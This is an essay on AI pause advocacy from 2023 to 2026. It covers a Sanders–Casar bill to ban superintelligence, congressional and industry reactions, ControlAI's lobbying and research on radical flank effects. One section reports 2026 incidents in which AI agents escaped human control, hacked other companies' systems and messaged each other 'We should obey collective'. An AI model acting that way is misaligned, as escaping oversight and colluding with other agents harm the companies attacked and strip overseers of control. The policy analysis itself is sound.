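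The pause has a condition for ending but no end date. Creating a cabinet department and writing its first rules could easily take more than a year, and a pause that long would use up the average seven-month lead that American models have had over Chinese ones. Its length would also depend on the president, who would appoint the department's head and could end the pause quickly with weak rules or prolong it by delaying the rules.

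The department would have to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also mentions export controls and coordination with allies. The American pause would begin whether or not China signed an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to pausing without China. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with Chinese President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

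| Text | What would stop | What would end the halt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training above GPT-4 | At least six months, and audited safety protocols | Agreement among laboratories, with governments as fallback |
| Time op-ed, March 2023 | Training above a falling cap on computing power | No stated condition | Treaties, chip tracking, airstrikes in the last resort |
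| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | New laws on safety, jobs, energy and more | Inspections, subpoenas, control of permits |
| Sanders–Casar pause, September 2026 | Development of the most advanced AI | Safety rules from a new department | Prison, dissolution of companies |
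| Sanders–Casar ban, September 2026 | Superintelligence and systems with its precursor traits | Nothing, unless Congress repeals it | Prison, dissolution of companies, destruction of the system |

The bill's pause, which lasts until safety rules are written, is a stronger version of the moratorium that the letter proposed as a fallback. The department's powers over plans and releases resemble the licensing that Anthony Aguirre asked senators for in July 2023.

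The ban is closer to Yudkowsky's shutdown. As written, it would last longer than anything in the op-ed or the 2025 statement, since both would allow superintelligence once people know how to build it safely. But the sponsors' summary includes no ceiling on computing power, let alone one that falls over time, and no threat of force against other countries. Yudkowsky would probably say that a ban on a finished capability comes too late, because developers may not know that a system is superintelligent until they have trained it. The precursor traits seem meant to make developers stop earlier.

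### Who resisted

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. In 2023, opponents of a pause had worried about falling behind in AI generally. Trump spoke specifically of winning superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar wanted to prohibit.

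Republicans controlled Congress, and the Associated Press gave the bill "long odds". Speaker Mike Johnson, who set the House's timetable, was already under pressure over AI. Members were begging him to keep the House in session and do something about the threat, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 16 September, Reps. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for immediate action, according to Trahan's office. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but that there was no quick path to a law. This pressure on Johnson can't be counted as support for Sanders, because asking for action is very different from asking for a pause.

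David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argued on 12 September that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their warnings were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. The challenge was fair, as Sanders had made much the same point from the other side when he asked the companies to keep their promises.

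Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, said that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake", objecting that it would mean losing medical progress, productivity and cheaper goods (ITIF, 2026). This is a good objection to a permanent ban if those benefits depend on superintelligence, but a weaker one if current systems, or slightly better ones, could deliver most of them.

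The more telling reservations came from people who shared the sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he thought "a more measured approach" was necessary and didn't endorse the ban. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, so he evidently didn't oppose all limits. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also wanted an agreement with China, on inspections and safety standards. Possible presidential candidates were hurrying out AI plans that month. Among them, Wes Moore of Maryland proposed regulation and Gavin Newsom of California sped up a state law on independent oversight.

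Some laboratory employees were bolder than these politicians. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who worked on safety at OpenAI, backed the bill. So did Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, but the bill had not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. On 2 December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. The declaration has no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency. "I would rather be safe than sorry," he said (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

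Five days later Time published an interview in which Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models. It was her first such call, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). She also wanted to halt new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China.

Slotkin may matter more to the prospects of a pause than another progressive would. She is a former CIA analyst, and she presented the pause as a matter of national security, which was the main reason for rejecting one in 2023. Her proposal also deals with China more directly than the pause letter did, because it includes the ban on chip sales. She wants a joint committee to oversee AI safety, modelled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946.

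Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's other incoming Democratic senator, has backed proposals similar to Sanders's, Curi (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*. Even with him, there are only a handful of named supporters in a Congress of 535 members. In December Beyer joined George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to start a House caucus on AI safety. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice". Beyer had once said that Congress should not ignore Hinton's fears about the end of humanity, so he too had accepted the concern but chosen a milder remedy.

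A Democratic majority can give the bill a hearing, but passing it would be harder. Sanders expects to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, but the September bill went to the Commerce Committee. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto this one.

### What brought the pause back

The reasons Sen. Bernie Sanders gave changed during 2026. In March he quoted the 2023 letter. His office's announcement of the September bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, doesn't mention the letter. It begins with the summer's accidents, in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and hacked other companies' systems, as all three companies acknowledged. It quotes messages that OpenAI's agents had sent each other, including "We should obey collective", and notes that the company took nearly two weeks to discover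 the breach.

Sanders also cited the companies' own commitments. OpenAI and Meta had said in 2025 that they would halt development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. He could therefore present a pause as something the industry had already promised. Those promises could be traced back to the letter, which had asked for safety protocols, but the connection is weak.

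Most of this is due to more capable models. In 2023, agents couldn't have coordinated an attack on another company, and nobody at OpenAI was suggesting that GPT-4 might qualify as AGI.

Treating Amodei's essay of 12 September as a cause requires more caution. In it he called for slower development and warned that rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct. These responses weakened the argument of politicians who had rejected a pause on the grounds that the industry would never accept one.

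But Sanders and Casar had announced their bill nine days before the essay, so the essay can't explain why they proposed it. Berkowitz suggests that the companies endorsed a slower pace partly to avoid a crackdown like the one Sanders wanted. The essay more plausibly influenced what came afterwards, including Slotkin's call in December.

The chiefs had also endorsed something milder than the bill. Amodei thought any slowdown should go no further than America's lead allowed, and in December he said he was open to a verifiable pause only if it was "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely.

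Opposition to data centres also made lawmakers more willing to propose a pause. By March 2026 more than 100 communities had imposed moratoriums on data centres, and in November voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them. People oppose data centres for many reasons unrelated to extinction, such as the cost of electricity. But this opposition made it ordinary for an elected official to propose a halt to part of the AI industry, and Sanders called for a federal halt to data centres before he called for one to AI development.

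### Elmore's argument about forgetting

Elmore thinks the early advocates get too little credit because people forget what they used to believe. She gives the example of gay marriage. Almost no adult she knew supported it in 2000, she writes, yet many people now remember having always been on the tolerant side. In her view, people remember themselves as a little more progressive than average, and then apply that impression to whatever the current standard is. Once the Overton window has moved, the new position feels obvious and its early advocates seem to have faced little resistance.

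Berkowitz's article about the laboratory chiefs says that Musk "had pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk was the best-known signatory of the pause letter, although Berkowitz may have been thinking of more recent calls.

Elmore argues convincingly that the discussion had moved a long way by mid-2026. The Berkeley experts had told her that extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement. Three years later Mitt Romney, a former senator and Republican presidential candidate, called it "our highest and most urgent national priority".

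Some of her other examples show less than she thinks. She describes the White House's use of export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable as a partial pause, but that restricted a finished model and didn't stop anyone from training the next one. She also cites Sacks, who had wanted to "let the private sector cook", answering "Yes" to an article arguing that companies should stop at once if their leaders' warnings were true. But he may have meant that the warnings were false, which would fit his dare to the laboratories in September better than a change of mind would.

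Forgetting can explain why advocates get little credit for a shift in opinion, but it can't show that they caused it. People would forget their old opinions just as easily if the hacking incidents had changed their minds. Elmore's account also suggests that the public was never the main obstacle. A pause polled well soon after the 2023 letter, but experts objected that voters didn't care enough about AI for that support to matter. By 2026 she could say that Americans ranked AI's dangers above abortion and guns. Frightening news and more powerful products explain that change at least as well as three years of campaigning.

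The advocates' best claim is the more modest one that they supplied something to propose, which an accident alone wouldn't do. When Sanders wanted a remedy in March 2026, the Future of Life Institute had already written two, and he put both into the findings of a bill. He might well have proposed a moratorium without them, since the same findings quote Hassabis and Amodei saying that they would support a slowdown if others joined. But those two had only said so that winter, while the pause letter, which Musk signed, had asked for a government moratorium three years earlier.

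## Did the calls cost their authors and allies credibility?

Campaigners can get an idea into a senator's bill even when most offices would rather not meet them. People who say the two texts of March 2023 backfired may mean that the texts hurt the credibility of the Future of Life Institute, of Yudkowsky and MIRI, or of the moderates, the advisers and researchers who shared some of the fear but backed neither text. The moderates arguably had the most to lose, because many of them already worked with governments.

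Invitations are the best evidence of credibility, but they are far from perfect. An office may invite a speaker for balance, and offices don't publish lists of the people they decided not to invite. After ChatGPT's release, Congress also wanted to hear from almost anyone who could explain AI, so the letter's authors could have gained access in 2023 but less than they would have without the letter.

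### Tegmark at the Senate's AI Insight Forum

The Future of Life Institute had some standing before the letter. It had lobbied on the EU's AI Act, and it was the UN Secretary-General's designated civil society organisation for recommendations on governing AI. Tegmark reminded senators of the UN role when he addressed them in October 2023 (*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*).

The second AI Insight Forum was one of a series of closed meetings at which experts advised senators. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, ran the series with three colleagues, including Mike Rounds, who had opposed a pause unless China joined it. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* reports that they invited 23 experts for 24 October, including Tegmark, the investor Marc Andreessen and the heads of several technology companies. The senators could easily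 have left Tegmark out if the letter had made them unwilling to deal with the institute.

Seven months after the letter, Tegmark, its best-known defender, still had to spend part of his statement correcting misunderstandings of the letter. He complained that many headlines had missed "a crucial nuance" and quoted the passage in which the institute said it did not want to pause AI development in general. Having to explain this was a real setback, though a small one for somebody who had the senators' attention.

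He then made five recommendations, most of which will look familiar.

| Subject | Pause letter, March 2023 | Tegmark's statement, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training above GPT-4, for at least six months | Development of "uncontrollable" AI, with no date for resuming |
| Audits | Outside audits of shared safety protocols, and certification | Independent audits and a licence before deployment, with the burden of proof on the developer |
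| Computing power | Tracking of large pools of it | Registration of large purchases, leases and training runs |
| Regulator | New authorities dedicated to AI | One federal authority for general-purpose AI |
| Liability | For harm that AI causes | The same, with no protection under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts |
| Research | Public money for technical safety | The same |
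| Watermarking | Yes | Not included |

At the meeting about innovation, Tegmark no longer asked for the six-month pause. He also did not ask for the power that Anthony Aguirre had asked Congress to create in July, which would have let the government halt training above GPT-4 immediately. Tegmark may have judged that a pause would be poorly received at such a meeting, or he may have thought it odd to ask for six months that had already passed.

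But he had not become a moderate. He divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and uncontrollable ones, which he equated with superintelligence. He wanted the government to refuse to license development of the uncontrollable kind until people could be "absolutely certain" they had sufficient protocols to control it. This was a call for an indefinite halt to developing something nobody had built, and the institute made much the same demand in its superintelligence statement two years later.

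The argument depends too much on a definition. Tegmark described superintelligence as AI that far exceeds people at virtually all mental tasks and "therefore by definition" escapes effective control. A senator who accepts that definition has already accepted the conclusion. The definition also makes Tegmark's condition for lifting the ban impossible to meet, since no protocol can control a system defined as uncontrollable.

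His other arguments suited the audience better. He wrote that existing systems, with further tuning and research, could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet imagined. He also argued that lax regulation can ruin an industry, which a senator who cared only about American business could have agreed with. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he said, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years.

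Tegmark took part in the forum, but he told the Washington Examiner that when he tried to bring up superintelligence, his main subject, another speaker recommended that they leave it alone. Six weeks later Schumer held a separate forum on "doomsday scenarios."

The institute's access lasted. Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* says Tegmark and Aguirre later testified at a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The letter doesn't seem to have hurt its prominent signatories either. Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all testified to the Senate within four months of signing.

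### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky had asked for much more than the institute, and reporters in the White House briefing room had laughed at his central claim. MIRI had mostly done technical research before 2023, so it had little earlier access to policymakers to compare with what followed. Yudkowsky did not testify at either of the 2023 Senate Judiciary hearings that discussed extreme risks. His most direct contact with a member of Congress that year seems to have been an appearance on Dan Crenshaw's podcast.

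Senators were still willing to hear from his organisation after the op-ed's comments on airstrikes. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, took part in Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios in December 2023, just over eight months after the op-ed, and later testified at the Canadian hearings.

In 2025, while he and Yudkowsky were seeking endorsements for their book, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, described the responses in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised it privately. None of the members of Congress who praised it privately was yet willing to endorse it publicly.

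Soares was promoting the book and presented all this as good news. The security professionals responded surprisingly well for a book that calls for an enforced worldwide halt. The response from Congress is better evidence of lost credibility, because a politician who agrees in private but won't be quoted presumably expects to be harmed by association with the authors or their claim. It's hard to say whether the authors or the claim put politicians off. An unknown author who had never mentioned airstrikes might also have struggled to get a congressman to endorse a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By January 2026, Brad Sherman was willing to hold up the book in Congress.

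### Moderates in Washington

Some moderates had worried for years that they would look crazy if they talked to officials about extinction. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, is the best account of somebody trying it soon after the two texts. Akash worked on policy for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, and had done little policy work before. In May and June 2023 he held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staffers, many of whom he had cold-emailed.

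He found busy people who knew little about AI and were grateful to anyone who would answer basic questions. He was prepared for them to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but some told him they were already worried about something like Skynet. Most were glad that somebody else was working on the problem and had no plans to work on it themselves.

Akash knew that staffers have to be polite in their jobs and wouldn't tell a visitor he had wasted their time, so he looked at what they did afterwards. Some introduced him to colleagues or sent him drafts their offices were working on, and he met two members of Congress this way. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a core part in another office's bill. By his count, only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill. One worked for a Republican and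 three for Democrats.

Akash describes no sign that the letter and the op-ed had turned Congress against people who feared extinction, though he arrived between five weeks and three months after they came out. His account is limited evidence, because offices that had been put off could have ignored his email. He also seldom emphasised superintelligence or loss of control, which made a good reception more likely. He included them in a longer list of dangers and later wished he had given them more weight. A commenter who had worked on AI policy in Washington added that the least powerful members have the offices that are easiest to get into, and that their staff are good at making visitors feel heard.

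Most of the resistance Akash describes came from his own side. One fairly prominent person in AI governance explicitly told him not to go. He also found that the safety community in Washington discouraged its members from speaking directly, although he accepted that some of them would lose influence if they did.

Other moderates also got meetings. Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy had met with more than 50 congressional staffers while drafting a model bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

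### The attack on the moderates' money

The moderates did come under attack that autumn. On 13 October, eleven days before Tegmark's forum, Politico published a long investigation of Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing catastrophes. Open Philanthropy had funded more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Horizon fellows worked for Rounds, Schumer's two other partners in the forums, and Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license advanced AI.

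The critics Politico quoted objected to the network's funding and its priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a fixation on "speculative" harms would lead lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial ties to Moskovitz or his foundation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the talk of cataclysm bordered on "fearmongering". Ethics experts thought funders should not pay the salaries of congressional staff who might write laws affecting the funders' interests.

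Jason Matheny is the most useful case for judging whether the pause letter was to blame. He had told senators in April that a verifiable international pause was close to impossible, yet Politico still presented him as a leading effective altruist whose organisation, RAND, had taken more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. To illustrate the network's fears, Politico used the extinction statement of May, which the moderates had organised themselves, and noted that Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million.

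The quiet approach also drew criticism for its secrecy. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers, then emailed it to people at another foundation's network and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan wasn't final. Venkatasubramanian complained that across the whole network "it's all kind of hidden". Critics could call the pause letter alarmist, self-interested or vague, but not secretive, because the Future of Life Institute had made it public.

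Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that most of the city's new AI think tanks had links to effective altruism. A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, reported that fellows had sometimes worked on policies that mattered to effective altruists.

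None of this proves that the moderates lost influence. Senator Martin Heinrich's office told Politico that it benefited from its fellows, and Blumenthal's said the senator made his own decisions. The moderates were evidently persuading people while their critics attacked them. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

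### Airstrikes, "doomers" and SB 1047

Opponents could have used the airstrike sentence against anyone who wanted to regulate AI. Andreessen more or less did this when he accused people who sincerely believed AI was dangerous of calling for violence, though most of them had never proposed airstrikes. Many moderates feared this kind of guilt by association.

Officials who used the sentence to defeat a moderate bill are harder to find. The obvious place to look is the fight over SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety protocols, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. The bill would not have paused development or required developers to get a licence.

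Soares discusses the bill in his 2025 essay and quotes two Republicans on AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulations would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance said that they would entrench the big technology companies. People make these objections to ordinary technology laws, so both men could have raised them without the Time op-ed. Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill in September 2024, objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Opponents may well have talked about bombing data centres in private, but the reasons politicians gave publicly for rejecting moderate rules were mostly about China, competition and the design of the rules.

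"Doomer" has been a more useful insult, because it fits anybody who expects a catastrophe, whatever they want to do about it. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked a "doomer industrial complex" funded by "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) traced most of that money to the effective altruism community, but distinguished organisations in the community that wanted pauses or heavy regulation from others such as Open Philanthropy. Sacks's phrase covers both, so it could include a researcher who had deliberately not signed the pause letter but had taken a grant.

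This counts as damage to the moderates, but the two calls probably contributed little to it. The funding and the fear of extinction both existed before March 2023, and an opponent could have discredited them without either call.

### What ControlAI heard in Westminster

The best evidence in Britain comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. Its advisers brief parliamentarians and then ask them to publicly support a statement. The statement begins with the risk of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but not for a pause.

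Early on, Leticia García Martínez showed the group's statement to some MPs and staffers, who all told her that nobody would sign a statement with the word "extinction" in it. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025, and that a third of those her team met had given their support. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings and the statement had more than 100 supporters, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

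A support rate like this would be surprising if the 2023 calls had made extinction too embarrassing to mention. The figure comes from a campaigner describing her own campaign, and people who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are more open to the subject than those who don't. But the public signatures are real, and a politician takes some risk by signing such a text.

García Martínez also explains how she makes up for her own lack of authority. If she says that AI could cause extinction, she has to prove it. So she hands parliamentarians the extinction statement of May 2023, which did not call for a halt, and lets them read the signatories' names. Some reply that the laboratory chiefs on the list are hyping their products. She then points to Hinton's departure from Google and to employees who risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

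lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared the group with eight other British campaigns. The co-authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft, which they disclosed. They counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after sixteen months of outreach, and ranked the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. That ranking is a bit generous. Of the 125, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, which leaves about 46 MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in twelve months, though it started with a famous cause and well-connected leaders.

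In the same comparison, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The group had concentrated on backbenchers, so this doesn't prove that ministers refused to see it. Backbenchers can question ministers, but ministers decide policy, so companies still had more direct access to the decision-makers.

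Some of the statement's supporters have since gone further. MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence in December 2025, and the Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties, tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He also introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that private members' bills like his very rarely become law.

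American campaigners who openly ask for a halt have achieved less, but congressional offices do meet with them. PauseAI's supporters lobbied staffers in 2026 for a treaty with China to halt frontier AI. One participant found the meetings hard to judge but mildly encouraging, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

### Does asking for a pause use up political capital?

Carl Shulman, who has worked on AI risk for many years, did not sign the pause letter, partly because he thought a voluntary pause in 2023 might achieve little and use up governments' limited willingness to pause. He thought a pause would achieve far more later, once AI was speeding up AI research. He preferred measures such as the reporting rules in Biden's executive order, which slow almost nothing down and let officials see when something dangerous is coming. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement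 among all the great powers.

Others who shared the fear accepted that a pause might be good policy but thought it was bad politics. They pointed to opponents of new housing in England, who ask for affordable homes, attractive designs and protected countryside rather than a pause in housebuilding. These demands are hard to argue against, and developers often can't meet them all. On this view, safety advocates should ask for audits, impact assessments and proof of safety, which could slow the laboratories just as much without anyone having to defend the word "pause". But an advocate who secretly hopes that nobody can meet these conditions will have a new credibility problem if people find out.

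Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, made the fullest version of the political argument in *Press Play To Continue* in the spring of 2026, soon after Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed their moratorium on data centres. He thought an alliance of the populist left and right would frighten off the moderates whose votes any bill needs. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the moratorium within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expected other politicians to denounce it too, as an easy way to show that their own proposals were not hostile to technology.

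This is the clearest evidence that a demand for a halt can provoke moderates, although this proposal came three years after the letter. But if a senator can make a regulation bill look reasonable by denouncing Sanders, Sanders has helped that bill. Leicht also wrote that his preferred first steps, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, were going "pretty well", which would be surprising if pause advocates were undermining everyone else's efforts. He cited a recent proposal by Elissa Slotkin as proof that moderates were ignoring the pause, but by December she was calling for a pause herself.

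Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argues that advocates can't save their demand for the right moment. She thinks a pause becomes more popular as people get used to hearing about it, so anyone who ever wants one has to start asking early. She also doubts that advocates had the moderates' support to begin with.

Shulman and Elmore disagree about whether drawing on political willingness uses it up or strengthens it. Events since 2023 fit Elmore's view somewhat better. Campaigners repeatedly asked for halts, and more politicians supported them in 2026 than in 2023. But no government has imposed a pause on training, so nobody has tested Shulman's main worry, that an early pause which achieved little would make a later one impossible.

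### Is it dishonest to ask for less?

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs himself Gabe made the opposite accusation, that moderates were damaging the credibility of people who wanted a halt. They said many members of the safety community told them privately that a saner world would stop the race to build AI as capable as people, but publicly endorsed milder measures, such as the laboratories' own scaling policies. As a result, they argued, politicians heard that most experts on AI safety saw an acceptable way to continue, and anyone who asked for a halt looked like a crank. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, and said that Dario Amodei had already used his company's policy to make a moratorium sound extreme.

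"Lying" is too strong a word for much of this. One commenter pointed out that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or the laboratories really believed what Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. If they didn't, they were disagreeing honestly. Even so, people who privately favour a halt but don't say so make it harder for others to speak up.

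A third commenter gave a better example than any in the original post. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Blumenthal mistook Sam Altman's old warning about the end of humanity for one about jobs, and Altman answered by talking about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. When pressed again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he still did not correct Blumenthal's misunderstanding.

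Soares thinks this kind of understatement fails even as a tactic. He describes a dinner where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares applies the same reasoning to SB 1047. As he tells it, the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports, and lawmakers could tell that this didn't match a belief that everyone might die. They concluded, he says, that its supporters were after something else, such as protecting the big companies from competition. His description understates the bill, which also covered shutdowns and lawsuits. A friend who had helped write it drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder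 bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the veto fits both theories.

The two camps disagree even about what counts as a setback. In 2025 an interviewer asked Vice President Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who had sympathised with the letter's signatories in 2023, said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took this to mean that Vance was determined to race, but Soares was encouraged because he thought Vance was considering the real problem.

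The praise for Soares's book is his strongest evidence for blunt speech, and it surprised even the friend who had worked on SB 1047. But the friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been blunter. Bluntness might not have worked in 2023, even though it worked in 2025 after two more years of progress in AI.

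## What does research on movements with radical wings predict?

Soares and his friend drew opposite lessons from one vetoed bill. Sociologists and psychologists have more data on how a movement's extreme wing affects support for its moderates, which they call the radical flank effect, but their data come from other movements, mainly civil rights, animal rights and climate.

In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines how radical a group is by how legitimate outside audiences find its aims, rhetoric and tactics. The same text can therefore be radical to one audience and fairly ordinary to another. In 2023 almost nobody in Congress endorsed the pause letter, which made it radical there, but a pause polled well with the public.

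### How an extreme wing could help or hurt

An extreme wing can help moderates by making their proposals seem milder in comparison. A congressional staffer who has just read a demand to shut down every large GPU cluster may find a licensing scheme mild, though the same scheme might have sounded like heavy regulation a week earlier. This only works if the staffer hears about both proposals within a fairly short time and notices that different people are making them.

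Association has the opposite effect. A staffer who remembers the airstrike sentence may assume that a visitor who only wants audits secretly supports airstrikes too. This happens when the staffer sees everyone who fears extinction as one movement, an impression opponents can encourage. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, suspect that association also gets stronger when more time passes between hearing about the radicals and the moderates, though they didn't test this.

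Radicals can also create a crisis that the authorities end by granting some of the moderates' demands. Strikes and riots can do this, but an open letter alone can't, because a government can ignore it without facing any disruption.

### Who gave money to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines was the first to study the effect systematically. He asked whether militant Black organisations had damaged the civil rights movement, as many people believed. He compared seven organisations between 1952 and 1970, from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical of the seven, using donations and other outside income as his measure of support. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews the resulting book.

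The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income fell for SNCC and for the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical group. Haines concluded that white donors had responded to the radicals by giving money to the moderates.

Haines's evidence is suggestive but not very strong. Morgan points out that Haines had to estimate 46 per cent of the income figures or leave them blank. Haines also included no figures for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although their growing appeal was part of his argument. Civil rights was becoming one of the biggest issues in American politics, which would have brought respectable organisations more money anyway. The pause letter's effect is similarly hard to measure because ChatGPT was also drawing attention to AI.

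Haines also looked at laws, which are closer to the subject here. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both met long-standing demands of moderate organisations. Haines took this to mean that officials who had to choose between radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones. But those officials faced unrest in the streets, and Congress risked nothing similar in 2023 by ignoring Yudkowsky.

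### Radical demands and radical tactics

Radicals often have both extreme aims and extreme methods, so it is hard to tell which affects the moderates. Simpson and colleagues separated the aims from the methods in two online experiments.

In the first, 1,116 people, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on factory farms, others that it wanted to end all human consumption of animals. In some versions its activists marched peacefully, and in others they blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group that demonstrated peacefully against cruelty, and rated their support for it.

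In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about groups in the climate movement. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. It either marched and taught, or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

| What participants had read about the other group | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
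|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

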